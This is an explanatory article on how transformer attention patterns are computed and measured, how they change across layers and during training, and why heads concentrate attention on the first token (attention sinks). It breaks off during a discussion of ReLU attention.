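# How attention patterns change across transformer layers, and whether they can be constrained

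## What an attention pattern is and how it is measured

An attention pattern is a square table of numbers computed by a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of small pieces, and each row of the table shows how much it draws on each available piece when processing one of them. A large model computes a thousand or more of these tables for a single input, because it has dozens of layers and each layer runs many attention operations in parallel. Researchers plot the tables to follow how information moves from the first layer to the last. Some have also proposed models that constrain the tables to follow a fixed mathematical rule, hoping to make the network faster or easier to understand. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on what the numbers mean, and plots make them look more informative than they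 are.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, the name "Ralph" is often one token when it follows a space and two ("R" and "alph") when it doesn't. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers set during training. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

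This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. Each layer has two parts. Attention usually comes first. A feed-forward network, often called an MLP, then takes the updated vector and puts it through two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the whole update in one line, which in words is:

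new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so what one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. A head in layer 20 can read something that layer 3 wrote.

The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Without attention, a model could only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". After the last layer, a final matrix turns each token's stream into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which is the model's prediction of the next token.

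### The attention formula

A layer's heads are the attention operations it runs in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query encodes the features to search for, the key encodes the features that queries are matched against, and the value is the content the token passes on. To calculate how much token i draws on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and a large total means a good match.

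Stack all the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, and the head's work fits on one line:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M), output = AV

A is the attention pattern. Apart from M, the formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The number d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the formula divides by √d because dot products tend to grow with d, and very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

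Softmax turns a row of scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the row's results, so no weight is negative and every row sums to one. Mathematicians call a matrix with these two properties row-stochastic.

M is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) writes the mask as a matrix that adds 0 to the permitted scores and minus infinity to the rest. Since e to the minus infinity is zero, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero, so every entry above the diagonal of A is zero.

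In the three-token sequence "The cat sat", "sat" might have scaled scores of 1.95 for "The", 0 for "cat" and 0.69 for itself. Raising e to these powers gives about 7, 1 and 2, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The mask stops "cat" from attending to "sat", so "cat" has only two scores. If these are 1.39 for "The" and 0 for itself, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. "The" can attend only to itself, so its weight there is 1 whatever the score.

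| Token | attends to "The" | attends to "cat" | attends to "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| sat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Now give the tokens some values, with two entries each to keep the arithmetic short: (0.1, 0) for "The", (0, 3) for "cat" and (2, 1) for "sat". The head's output for "sat" is the weighted sum:

0.7 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 3) + 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.47, 0.5)

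Finally, a fourth learned matrix, the output projection, projects this short vector to the full width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. The 2017 paper describes this step as joining the outputs of all heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as projecting each head's output separately and adding the results, so researchers can study a head on its own.

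### Where a head reads and what it moves

In the earlier sum for "sat", the token "The" has 70% of the attention but adds only (0.07, 0) to the output, a vector of length 0.07. "Cat" has 10% of the attention and adds a vector of length 0.3. "Sat" adds the most, about 0.45. A plot of the pattern would show "The" with the largest weight in the row, although it contributes least to the output.

The pattern depends only on queries and keys, not on values or the output projection. Interpretability researchers call the two halves of a head the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which the QK circuit describes where to attend and the OV circuit describes what the head reads and writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. If the value of "The" were (10, 0) instead of (0.1, 0), the output for "sat" would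 change from (0.47, 0.5) to (7.4, 0.5), but this head's attention pattern would stay the same.

Real models also put large weights on tokens that add little to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, an older language model without a causal mask, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put remarkably large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of what each token added to the output (weight times value, after the output projection) and found that the separators added little. Their large weights went with short value vectors, and the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Gu and colleagues report that in LLaMA3-8B, a causal model from Meta, the first token's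 value vectors are much shorter than average. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) suggests giving all value vectors the same length, which standard models do not do, so that the weights can be read in the intuitive way.

A plot also does not show why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Their earlier method, which treated the attention patterns as fixed, correctly traced the answer back to the first "Sally" but did not explain why the heads attended to that token. So they broke the attention scores down into pairs of features, one from the query's side and one from the key's. The relevant heads matched on both being a name and being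 the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of those heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

Even this method explains scores, not weights. Softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a token's weight can rise just because other tokens' scores fell.

### Measuring a single pattern

Nobody can inspect a thousand plots per input, so researchers boil each pattern down to a few numbers.

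Row entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. For a row with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, it is −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ, where terms with zero weight count as zero. Over n tokens, it ranges from 0, when all the attention goes to one token, to ln n, when the attention is spread evenly. The last row of the example gives 0.25 + 0.23 + 0.32 = 0.80, out of a possible 1.10. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) averages row entropy over all rows and calls the result the mixing score. For the example, the mixing score is (0 + 0.50 + 0.80)/3 = 0.43.

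Heads with low entropy can have quite different attention patterns. Entropy is zero when every token attends only to the first token, only to itself (an identity head), or only to its predecessor. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point this out, and they distinguish the cases by also comparing the attention on the first token with the attention on the diagonal.

The sink score works on columns instead of rows. An attention sink is a token of little meaning, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention. A token's sink score is the average of its column, meaning the mean attention it receives:

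sink score of token k = (A₁ₖ + A₂ₖ + … + Aₜₖ)/t, for a text of t tokens

For "The" this is (1 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.83. The sink rate of a layer is the fraction of its heads in which the score reaches 0.3. Gu and colleagues, who introduced the threshold, averaged over all the layers of a model. They divided by the number of rows that can attend to the token instead of by all t rows, which makes no difference for the first token but gives 0.2 instead of 0.07 for "sat".

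The 0.3 threshold deserves some caution. Gu and colleagues write that they know of no principled way to choose it. They chose 0.3 because it was strict and fairly insensitive to text length, but they still recommend fixing the length, for instance at 64 tokens. Length matters because the first token's attention to itself is always 1, so its score in a text of t tokens cannot fall below 1/t. With three tokens the minimum is 0.33, so every possible pattern counts as a sink, including the one in the example. With 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.07, so 0.3 is roughly four times the even level. With 1,024 tokens it is roughly forty times the even level, so sink rates are comparable only when the texts are about equally long.

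Other definitions are stricter. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a criterion that counts a token as a sink if its column sum exceeds the average column sum by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each row sums to 1, so the average column sum is exactly 1, and no column can sum to more than the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore cannot contain a sink, while the 0.3 rule finds a sink in 99% of LLaMA3-8B's heads on texts of ordinary language. The survey also requires that a sink contribute little despite the high attention it receives, which the sink score does not test.

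### Comparing two patterns

We need a distance to measure how much a pattern changes between layers. Suppose "sat" has weights p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) in one layer and q = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) in the next.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two rows divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the rows are identical and 0 when no token receives weight in both. Here it is 0.29/0.54, or about 0.54. The same measure can compare whole patterns, by treating each matrix as one long vector, and it can also compare queries, keys or outputs.

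Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the rows as probability distributions. Let m be the midpoint, (p + q)/2. Then:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ)

The result is 0 for identical rows and at most ln 2, about 0.69, for rows that share no token. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1, and papers do not always state the base. For p and q above, the result is 0.15. The simpler KL divergence compares p and q directly, but it depends on which row comes first and becomes infinite when one row has a zero where the other has some weight. *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer* (2019) chose Jensen-Shannon because it is symmetric and bounded, and most later work also uses it.

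*On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) proves that deleting some tokens from a row and rescaling the rest to sum to one produces a new row whose divergence from the old one depends only on how much weight the deleted tokens had. Deleting 20% of the weight always gives a divergence of about 0.075, however the remaining 80% is distributed. The divergence also doesn't measure whether the deleted tokens mattered to the output.

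The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling the heads together with their matrices gives exactly the same model. *RealFormer* (2020) uses this argument to show that head 5 in one layer has no special relation to head 5 in the next. Averaging all the heads in each layer avoids having to match them, but two layers can have the same average even if no head in one resembles any head in the other. For example, suppose one layer has a head that attends only to token 1 and another that attends only to token 2. Their average is an even split between the two tokens, the same as in a layer where both heads divide their attention evenly.

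A claim that two layers "have the same attention" is incomplete without the rule for matching their heads, because that rule affects the measured divergence. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared adjacent layers in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. With heads averaged, the divergence stayed below 0.05. Pairing heads by number raised it to around 0.2, no better than pairing them at random. Pairing each head with its closest match in the other layer brought it back below 0.1 in most layers.

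Layers with similar attention patterns don't necessarily do the same work, because neighbouring layers read from much the same positions but move different content. Mu and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between layers through each step of the attention computation. It rose sharply after the queries were multiplied by the keys, and fell again after multiplication by the values.

### What "evolve" can mean

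Researchers say that attention patterns evolve in three senses, and the measures above serve for all of them.

Here, a change in attention pattern mainly means a difference between layers within one forward pass, a single run of the model from input to output. The text and the model's learned matrices stay fixed during the run, but the pattern differs from layer to layer because each layer reads a residual stream that the previous layers have altered.

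Attention patterns also change during training, as the model's matrices change. Researchers can track this by comparing the same layer across successive saved versions of the model. Gu and colleagues trained a small model of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps and saw attention sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

Finally, attention patterns grow as a model generates text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how, for each new token, every head reads from the positions up to that point and writes the result to the current token's residual stream. Each step adds one row to the pattern and leaves the earlier rows unchanged, because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. Some methods combine this change during generation with change across layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding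 in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the newest row at each step, averages it over heads, and picks the layer whose row has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer's.

The senses are easy to confuse because the same words describe all of them. In Pythia 410M, a small open model built for research, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training. In the finished model, they emerge at layer 5 regardless of the input.

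## How attention patterns change from the first layer to the last

In most language models, attention spreads over many tokens in the first layers, goes mostly to the first token in the middle layers, and focuses on nearby tokens in the last few. The boundaries between these stages vary considerably across models, and the middle layers do more than is apparent from plots of their attention.

Studies of BERT in 2019 found that attention changes with depth. Heads in early layers attend to [CLS], the marker that opens every input, heads in middle layers to the separator [SEP], and heads in the deepest layers to full stops and commas. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 12-layer BERT and found similar patterns in the early and deepest layers, but in the middle layers attention gathered along the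 diagonal of the attention map instead of on [SEP]. Their plots also show that summing over many texts can hide a pattern. For a single text, the last layer's map has bright columns at the punctuation marks. In the summed map, these columns blur away, presumably because the marks are in different places in each text, leaving mostly a diagonal.

Findings about BERT don't carry over directly to current language models. BERT has no causal mask, so every token can attend to a separator at the end of the text. In a causal model, the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to.

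### Kinds of head and where they sit

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, is the most thoroughly mapped causal model. Its layers are numbered 0 to 11 here because most of this literature counts from 0.

In layer 0, a token's stream contains only the token's identity and its position, added together. For a given querying token, the score of token j is therefore roughly a sum of two parts, one for where token j is and one for what it is. The exponential in the softmax turns this sum into a product:

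weight on token j = pⱼ f(xⱼ) / Σₖ pₖ f(xₖ)

Here pⱼ depends only on the position and f(xⱼ) only on the token there. If f(xⱼ) is the same at every position, only the head's positional pattern remains, the weights it would give if all the tokens in the text were identical.

Eleven of the twelve heads in layer 0 fall into three groups:

- Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens, which helps the model recognise familiar sequences, such as a word that the tokenizer has split.
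- Heads 1 and 5 attend almost entirely to other copies of the current token.
- Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that fade exponentially with distance.

Together, the six heads in the last group output roughly a running average of the recent vocabulary, without word order. This average is enough for neurons in the next feed-forward network to detect a British context or a religious text.

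In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found five heads in layers 1 and 2 that mostly move information about position. Induction heads, which appear in layers 5 to 7, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. For example, if the text contains "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". Layers 9 and 10 contain name movers, which copy a name from the text to the place where the model has to produce it.

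People found these kinds by looking at plots or by testing for a pattern they already had in mind. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid both. They treated attention patterns as greyscale images and trained an image model, a masked autoencoder, to reconstruct patterns with half of their patches blanked out. The 72 million training patterns came from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They then grouped each head's patterns using the image model's summaries. The groups included the expected diagonals and vertical stripes, along with some square structures that they had not seen described before. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, so they probably reflect structure in the code.

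A classifier given only the group each head's pattern belonged to predicted whether StarCoder2's next token would be correct with 55 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, and several tasks stayed below 60%. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the examples were correct. Katzy and colleagues then switched off the heads that most influenced the classifier's predictions. On line endings, this gave the 15-billion-parameter model a net gain of 271 correct answers in 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. Those 2,000 cases were chosen so that half were errors, and a model that is usually right would have less to gain. In the smaller models, switching off 200 to 400 of these heads left no correct answers.

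### Three phases

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues turned such observations into a general account, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. They took measurements from six models of 410 million to about 8 billion parameters on 7,500 school maths problems, then repeated them on code, prose and harder maths. They also checked three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, but only on one problem.

Roughly the first 20% of layers mix information broadly, with a mixing score (average row entropy) above 0.7. The score then drops to between 0.3 and 0.4. The published formula doesn't divide by the maximum possible entropy, but these values are presumably fractions of it, since a raw entropy of 0.7 would mean attending to only about two tokens.

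The middle phase begins abruptly, when the first token's vector grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its normal length and the sink rate rises to nearly 1. The first token's value vectors are short, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore describe mixing between tokens as halted until about 85% of the model's depth.

In the remaining layers the lengths even out, and many heads shift their attention to the current token or the one before it. This last phase depends on how the model encodes position. Most current models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention scores can depend on the distance between tokens. Bloom 1.7B, the only one of the six models without rotary embeddings, went back to broad mixing.

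Xu (2026) found a similar profile with a different test in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. Xu counted a head as a sink head if the first token received at least 30 times as much attention as a typical other position, and more than any other kind of target by this measure. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, layers 0 to 3 have no sink heads. All eight heads in layer 4 qualify, as do five to seven per layer from layer 5 to layer 12 and four or five in each of the last three layers. In OLMo 1B, another open research model, sink heads first appear in layer 2 and fill almost every layer until the last, where 7 of 16 heads qualify.

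Xu found no sink heads in layers 0 and 1 of any of three models at any point in training, and concludes that the architecture prevents them. The companion study, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), found the same in all the models it covered. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B are sink heads. Only about ten heads in the model would then lack a sink, but its first two layers contain 64, so most of those must be sink heads. Xu's test puts each head in only one category, which may explain some of the difference, but if the architecture prevented sink heads in these layers, other tests should not find them there either.

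"Halted" is also too strong for the middle phase. GPT-2's induction heads are in the middle layers, and in Xu's three models every layer with an induction head also has sink heads. Most heads in these layers are inactive, but the prediction depends on the few that are active.

### Where the huge values come from

The first token's vector is so long because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values through the layers of Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early feed-forward networks produce them. The following layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the large values persist. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

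These feed-forward networks can produce such extremes because they multiply two linear functions of the same input. A nonlinear gate normally shapes one of the factors, but for the affected tokens it changes almost nothing. The output in one of the extreme coordinates is then approximately:

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a particular direction and λ is a very large number. A token whose vector points along s gets a huge value, and a token at right angles to s gets almost none. The extreme coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in almost constant proportions.

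*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the jump in attention to the first token (the attention sink) in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

### Why one huge vector means compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the middle phase compressed because the token vectors, taken together, lie almost along a single direction. To measure this, they stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The square of each singular value is the vectors' total squared length along one of a set of perpendicular directions. They divide each square by the sum of the squares to get that direction's share, then compute the entropy of the shares, which is near zero when one direction has almost all of the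 squared length.

They proved that a single long vector forces this entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. σ₁² is the most squared length that any one direction can capture, so it is at least as large as the amount along the first token's own direction. The first token contributes all of M. A token at an angle θ to it contributes its squared length times cos²θ. If α is the average of cos²θ, weighted by squared length, then:

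σ₁² ≥ M + αR

share of the main direction ≥ (M + αR)/(M + R)

Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 1,000 other tokens have vectors of length 1. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 1,000, so the main direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total, even if α is zero.

So the entropy can fall almost to zero while the other 1,000 vectors stay as varied as they were. Low entropy in the middle layers is mostly due to the first token, and testing whether the content tokens become more alike would require leaving that token out of the matrix.

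Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues correlated changes from one layer to the next rather than the levels themselves. Changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. The −0.9 is close to what the theorem's algebra requires, but nothing guarantees the 0.58, which varied considerably between models (standard deviation 0.25).

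They also argue that compression makes the middle layers useful for some tasks. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors did best between 25% and 75% of depth, whereas next-token predictions read from intermediate layers kept improving up to the last layer. The theorem does not explain this middle-layer peak, because it does not limit how varied the content tokens are.

### Removing one write to the first token

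An ablation on LLaMA3 8B gives the best evidence that massive activations cause the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the attention of layer 0 as usual. They then left out the feed-forward network's write to the first token, so that for this token:

new stream = old stream + attention output

They kept the feed-forward writes to all the other tokens and ran the later layers normally.

| | Normal run | After the ablation |
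|---|---|---|
| First token's length relative to other tokens | at least 100 times | within 2 times |
| Entropy of the token vectors | falls to 0.02 bits | stays at 0.4 to 0.5 bits |
| Sink rate | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 at every depth |

A single missing addition in layer 0 removed the sinks from the entire model.

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, by contrast, build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing one stage only partly reduces the compression. In some cases the sinks remained even after the compression disappeared. Sun and colleagues found that changing how a model normalises its vectors can suppress massive activations and leave the sinks in place. The ablation therefore shows how LLaMA3 8B produces its sinks, but it does not show that every model must produce them this way.

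### What is fixed and what varies

In a given model, the massive activation appears at the same layer for every prompt. This is expected when every prompt begins with the same token, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting that token's residual stream at any layer.

How much the heads use the sink depends on the prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the texts with the strongest and weakest sinks from a set of 20,000 web texts. Mixing in the early layers was almost the same for both groups. The sinks differed in the middle and late layers, where some heads are inactive on most prompts and switch on for particular ones.

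The phase boundaries differ much more between models than "20%" and "85%" suggest. This is where Sun and colleagues located the massive activations in four Qwen models, with layers counted from 0:

| Model | Number of layers | Written in layers | Cancelled in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3 and 4 | 26 and 27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 4 | 44 to 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 6 | 34 and 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 6 | 39 |

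In all four models, the cancellation comes in the last tenth of the network. The imbalance starts to shrink earlier because the other tokens' vectors grow, from around 40 to 60% of depth according to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. In LLaMA3 8B, an extreme case, the massive activation appears in layer 0 and lasts until the final layer, so nearly the whole network counts as "middle".

In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises instead because all token vectors start out very long and the early layers shrink every one except the first. In OpenAI's GPT OSS models, the sinks appear and disappear from one layer to the next, possibly because alternate layers restrict attention to a local window, so later tokens cannot attend to the first one in those layers.

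### What average patterns predict

If so much of the profile is fixed, an average pattern might be able to replace the real ones. To test this, Adler and colleagues recorded each head's average attention from one vocabulary entry, such as "October", to another across a large body of text. They call the resulting table a mean field. They then predicted the average vector of each vocabulary entry at every layer by starting from the model's input vectors and applying each layer's averages and feed-forward network in turn, without running the model on any text.

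The predictions matched the true averages well, with a cosine similarity over all layers of 0.91 in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B. Using layer 0's averages in every layer lowered the similarity to 0.56, 0.71 and 0.59, so the change in attention from layer to layer matters even for average behaviour. The study covers only the 1,000 most frequent entries, which make up about two thirds of ordinary text.

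Predicting a particular text is much harder. For this, Adler and colleagues used a version of the averages that depends on which tokens are in the context but ignores their order. Replacing GPT-2's attention with this version raised the prediction loss on natural text by 2.36, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about ten. On prompts that require copying an earlier sequence, the loss rose by 9.19, so the probability fell by a factor of nearly 10,000. The loss did not rise on random tokens, where the context doesn't help predict the next token.

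### When the profile appears in training

A newly initialised model has no such profile. Adler and colleagues made the same substitution in saved versions of Pythia with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Up to about step 100 of 143,000, it barely reduced performance, even though the models had already improved greatly. At that stage the models use which tokens are present but not their order. The substitution began to reduce performance noticeably soon after step 128, and the reduction grew sharply as induction heads formed, between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

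Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, offer an explanation for this early period. They proved that the weights of a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks at first reflect simple statistics of the training text, such as which words follow each other and which appear in the same contexts. The formula for these early weights is the same for every layer, so the layers begin to differ only later. Among the second, thirteenth and last layers of Pythia-1.4B, they found that the heads in the thirteenth diverged from one another fastest.

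The sinks start early but take a long time to spread. The start at about step 1,000 in Pythia 410M recurs in the two larger Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed. That date is rough, because they used one prompt and examined no saved version between steps 1 and 1,000. Xu gives more detail for Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads:

| Training step | Sink heads |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0 |
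| 3,000 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 38 |
| 143,000 | 74 |

In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appeared in layers 6 to 14 rather than spreading upwards from the bottom. Layer 4, which ended up with the most, had none at step 3,000. OLMo 1B changed more suddenly. After 117 billion training tokens, 7% of its heads were sink heads, all of them in layers 3 to 5. By 264 billion tokens, 70% were. Its induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, so the formation of induction heads and the rise in sink heads were separate events in that model.

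Single heads can change very quickly during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a head in Pythia-160M that puts 93% of its attention on a particular repeated mention at the end of training. That share was under 1% at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. In Pythia-410M, the corresponding head reached 72% at step 3,000 and later fell back to 34%. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examined 22 saved versions of two Pythia models for early signs in the weights that a head would become a previous-token head. The positional signature in the weights settled only when the behaviour appeared.

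The heads that perform a function early in training are often not the ones that perform it at the end. Xu compared the induction heads present at formation with the final set and found that only about a third of all these heads were in both sets. Some of the early ones became sinks, after which removing them no longer harmed the model's copying. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar turnover in the heads that make verbs agree with their subjects. None of the models studied had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000, although the behaviour often stabilised well before the end of training.

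### Whether a second training run gives the same heads

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. They made 50 versions of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five of each model the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one version, they found the head in the same layer of another version whose attention pattern was most similar, measured by cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts.

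In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, and it rose again towards the end. Part of this dip may come from how heads were matched. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so a close match is easy to find, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. The prompts had 5 to 50 tokens, and similarity fell sharply as they got longer, so scores could be much lower for the long texts that models usually process.

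The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which would explain how models with different heads can behave alike. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the stream, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for the heads. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made the heads of the deeper models considerably more alike and left their prediction quality almost unchanged. Both are optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, but AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at each step.

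## Why heads rest their attention on the first token

Every row of an attention pattern sums to one, so a head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. To add almost nothing to the residual stream, the head has to put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In most language models, that token is the first one. Researchers call this behavior a no-op ("no operation"), and it is the most common explanation of attention sinks. Other researchers argue that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much, or that sinks come from a single early layer and not from the sum-to-one rule.

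### Adding nothing under a fixed total

Suppose the value vectors have only one entry, which is 0.01 for the first token and 3 for one other token. If the first token has weight w, the head's output is:

output = 0.01w + 3(1 − w)

If a head splits its attention evenly between the first token, whose value is near 0, and another token with value 3, the output is about 1.5. To bring the output down to 0.1, the first token needs about 97% of the weight, so its score must be about 3.5 higher than the other token's. With 1,000 other tokens, all with value 3 and equal scores, the first token still needs about 97% of the weight, but its score must be about 10.4 higher than theirs.

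Ordinary values can also cancel out, for instance 3 and −3 with equal weights, but the weights needed would differ from text to text. The causal mask allows every token to attend to the first one. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the mask's role by removing it among the first ten tokens. Their GPT-2-style model still formed a sink, but on the fifth token.

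*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that clearly switches between active and inactive states. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the marker that opens the text. In the paper's example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

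Gu and colleagues gave each head of a 60-million-parameter model an extra slot for unused attention, with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. After training, the slot was a sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was a sink in none. In the standard model, the first token was a sink in 18% of heads. The loss was practically the same (3.72 against 3.73).

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that some tasks cannot be done without a sink. The proof uses an artificial task modelled on heads like the apostrophe head. The input is a sequence of at least four vectors. The first is a start marker, one of the others is a trigger at a random position j, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Three entries of each vector flag which kind it is. The remaining entries (at least two) hold random content, or zeros in the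 start marker.

The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger. There, it must output the average of all the tokens after the start marker, including the trigger itself:

target at the trigger = (x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ)/(j − 1)

The loss is the largest error at any position on any possible input, so being right most of the time is not enough.

Ran-Milo proved that a model with one softmax attention layer must form a sink at every non-trigger position if its loss is low enough. For any small ε and δ, there is a threshold η such that every one-layer model with a loss of at most η will, with probability at least 1 − δ, give the start marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions.

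The proof assumes an accurate model without a sink and derives a contradiction:

1. At some position where the output must be zero, an ordinary token z receives a weight of at least γ, a fixed number that does not shrink with the loss.
2. The value vector of z must then be almost zero, with a length of order η/γ. Ran-Milo rules out cancellation between tokens by reducing the problem to short sequences.
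3. The same is true of a whole range of ordinary tokens. The range includes two, z and z′, that differ clearly in one content entry and agree in all the others.
4. Now consider two three-token sequences: start marker, z, trigger, and start marker, z′, trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by (z − z′)/2. The model's outputs cannot differ in this way, because z and z′ contribute almost nothing and the trigger contributes only along one fixed direction.

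A model without a sink can output zero only by setting the value vectors of ordinary tokens to zero, and then it cannot average those tokens' content when the trigger appears. The start marker avoids this conflict because its value vector doesn't have to carry content. It attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector has to be near zero anyway.

The result for models with several layers is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, on inputs whose trigger is at position 3 or later, at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. The theorem doesn't specify which layer or position. Ran-Milo's experiments are consistent with this. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the start marker, while others had clear sinks.

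Ran-Milo also showed that the same task needs no sink if the weights don't have to sum to one. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and ReLU attention uses this rule:

weight of token k at position i = max(0, score)/(i − 1)

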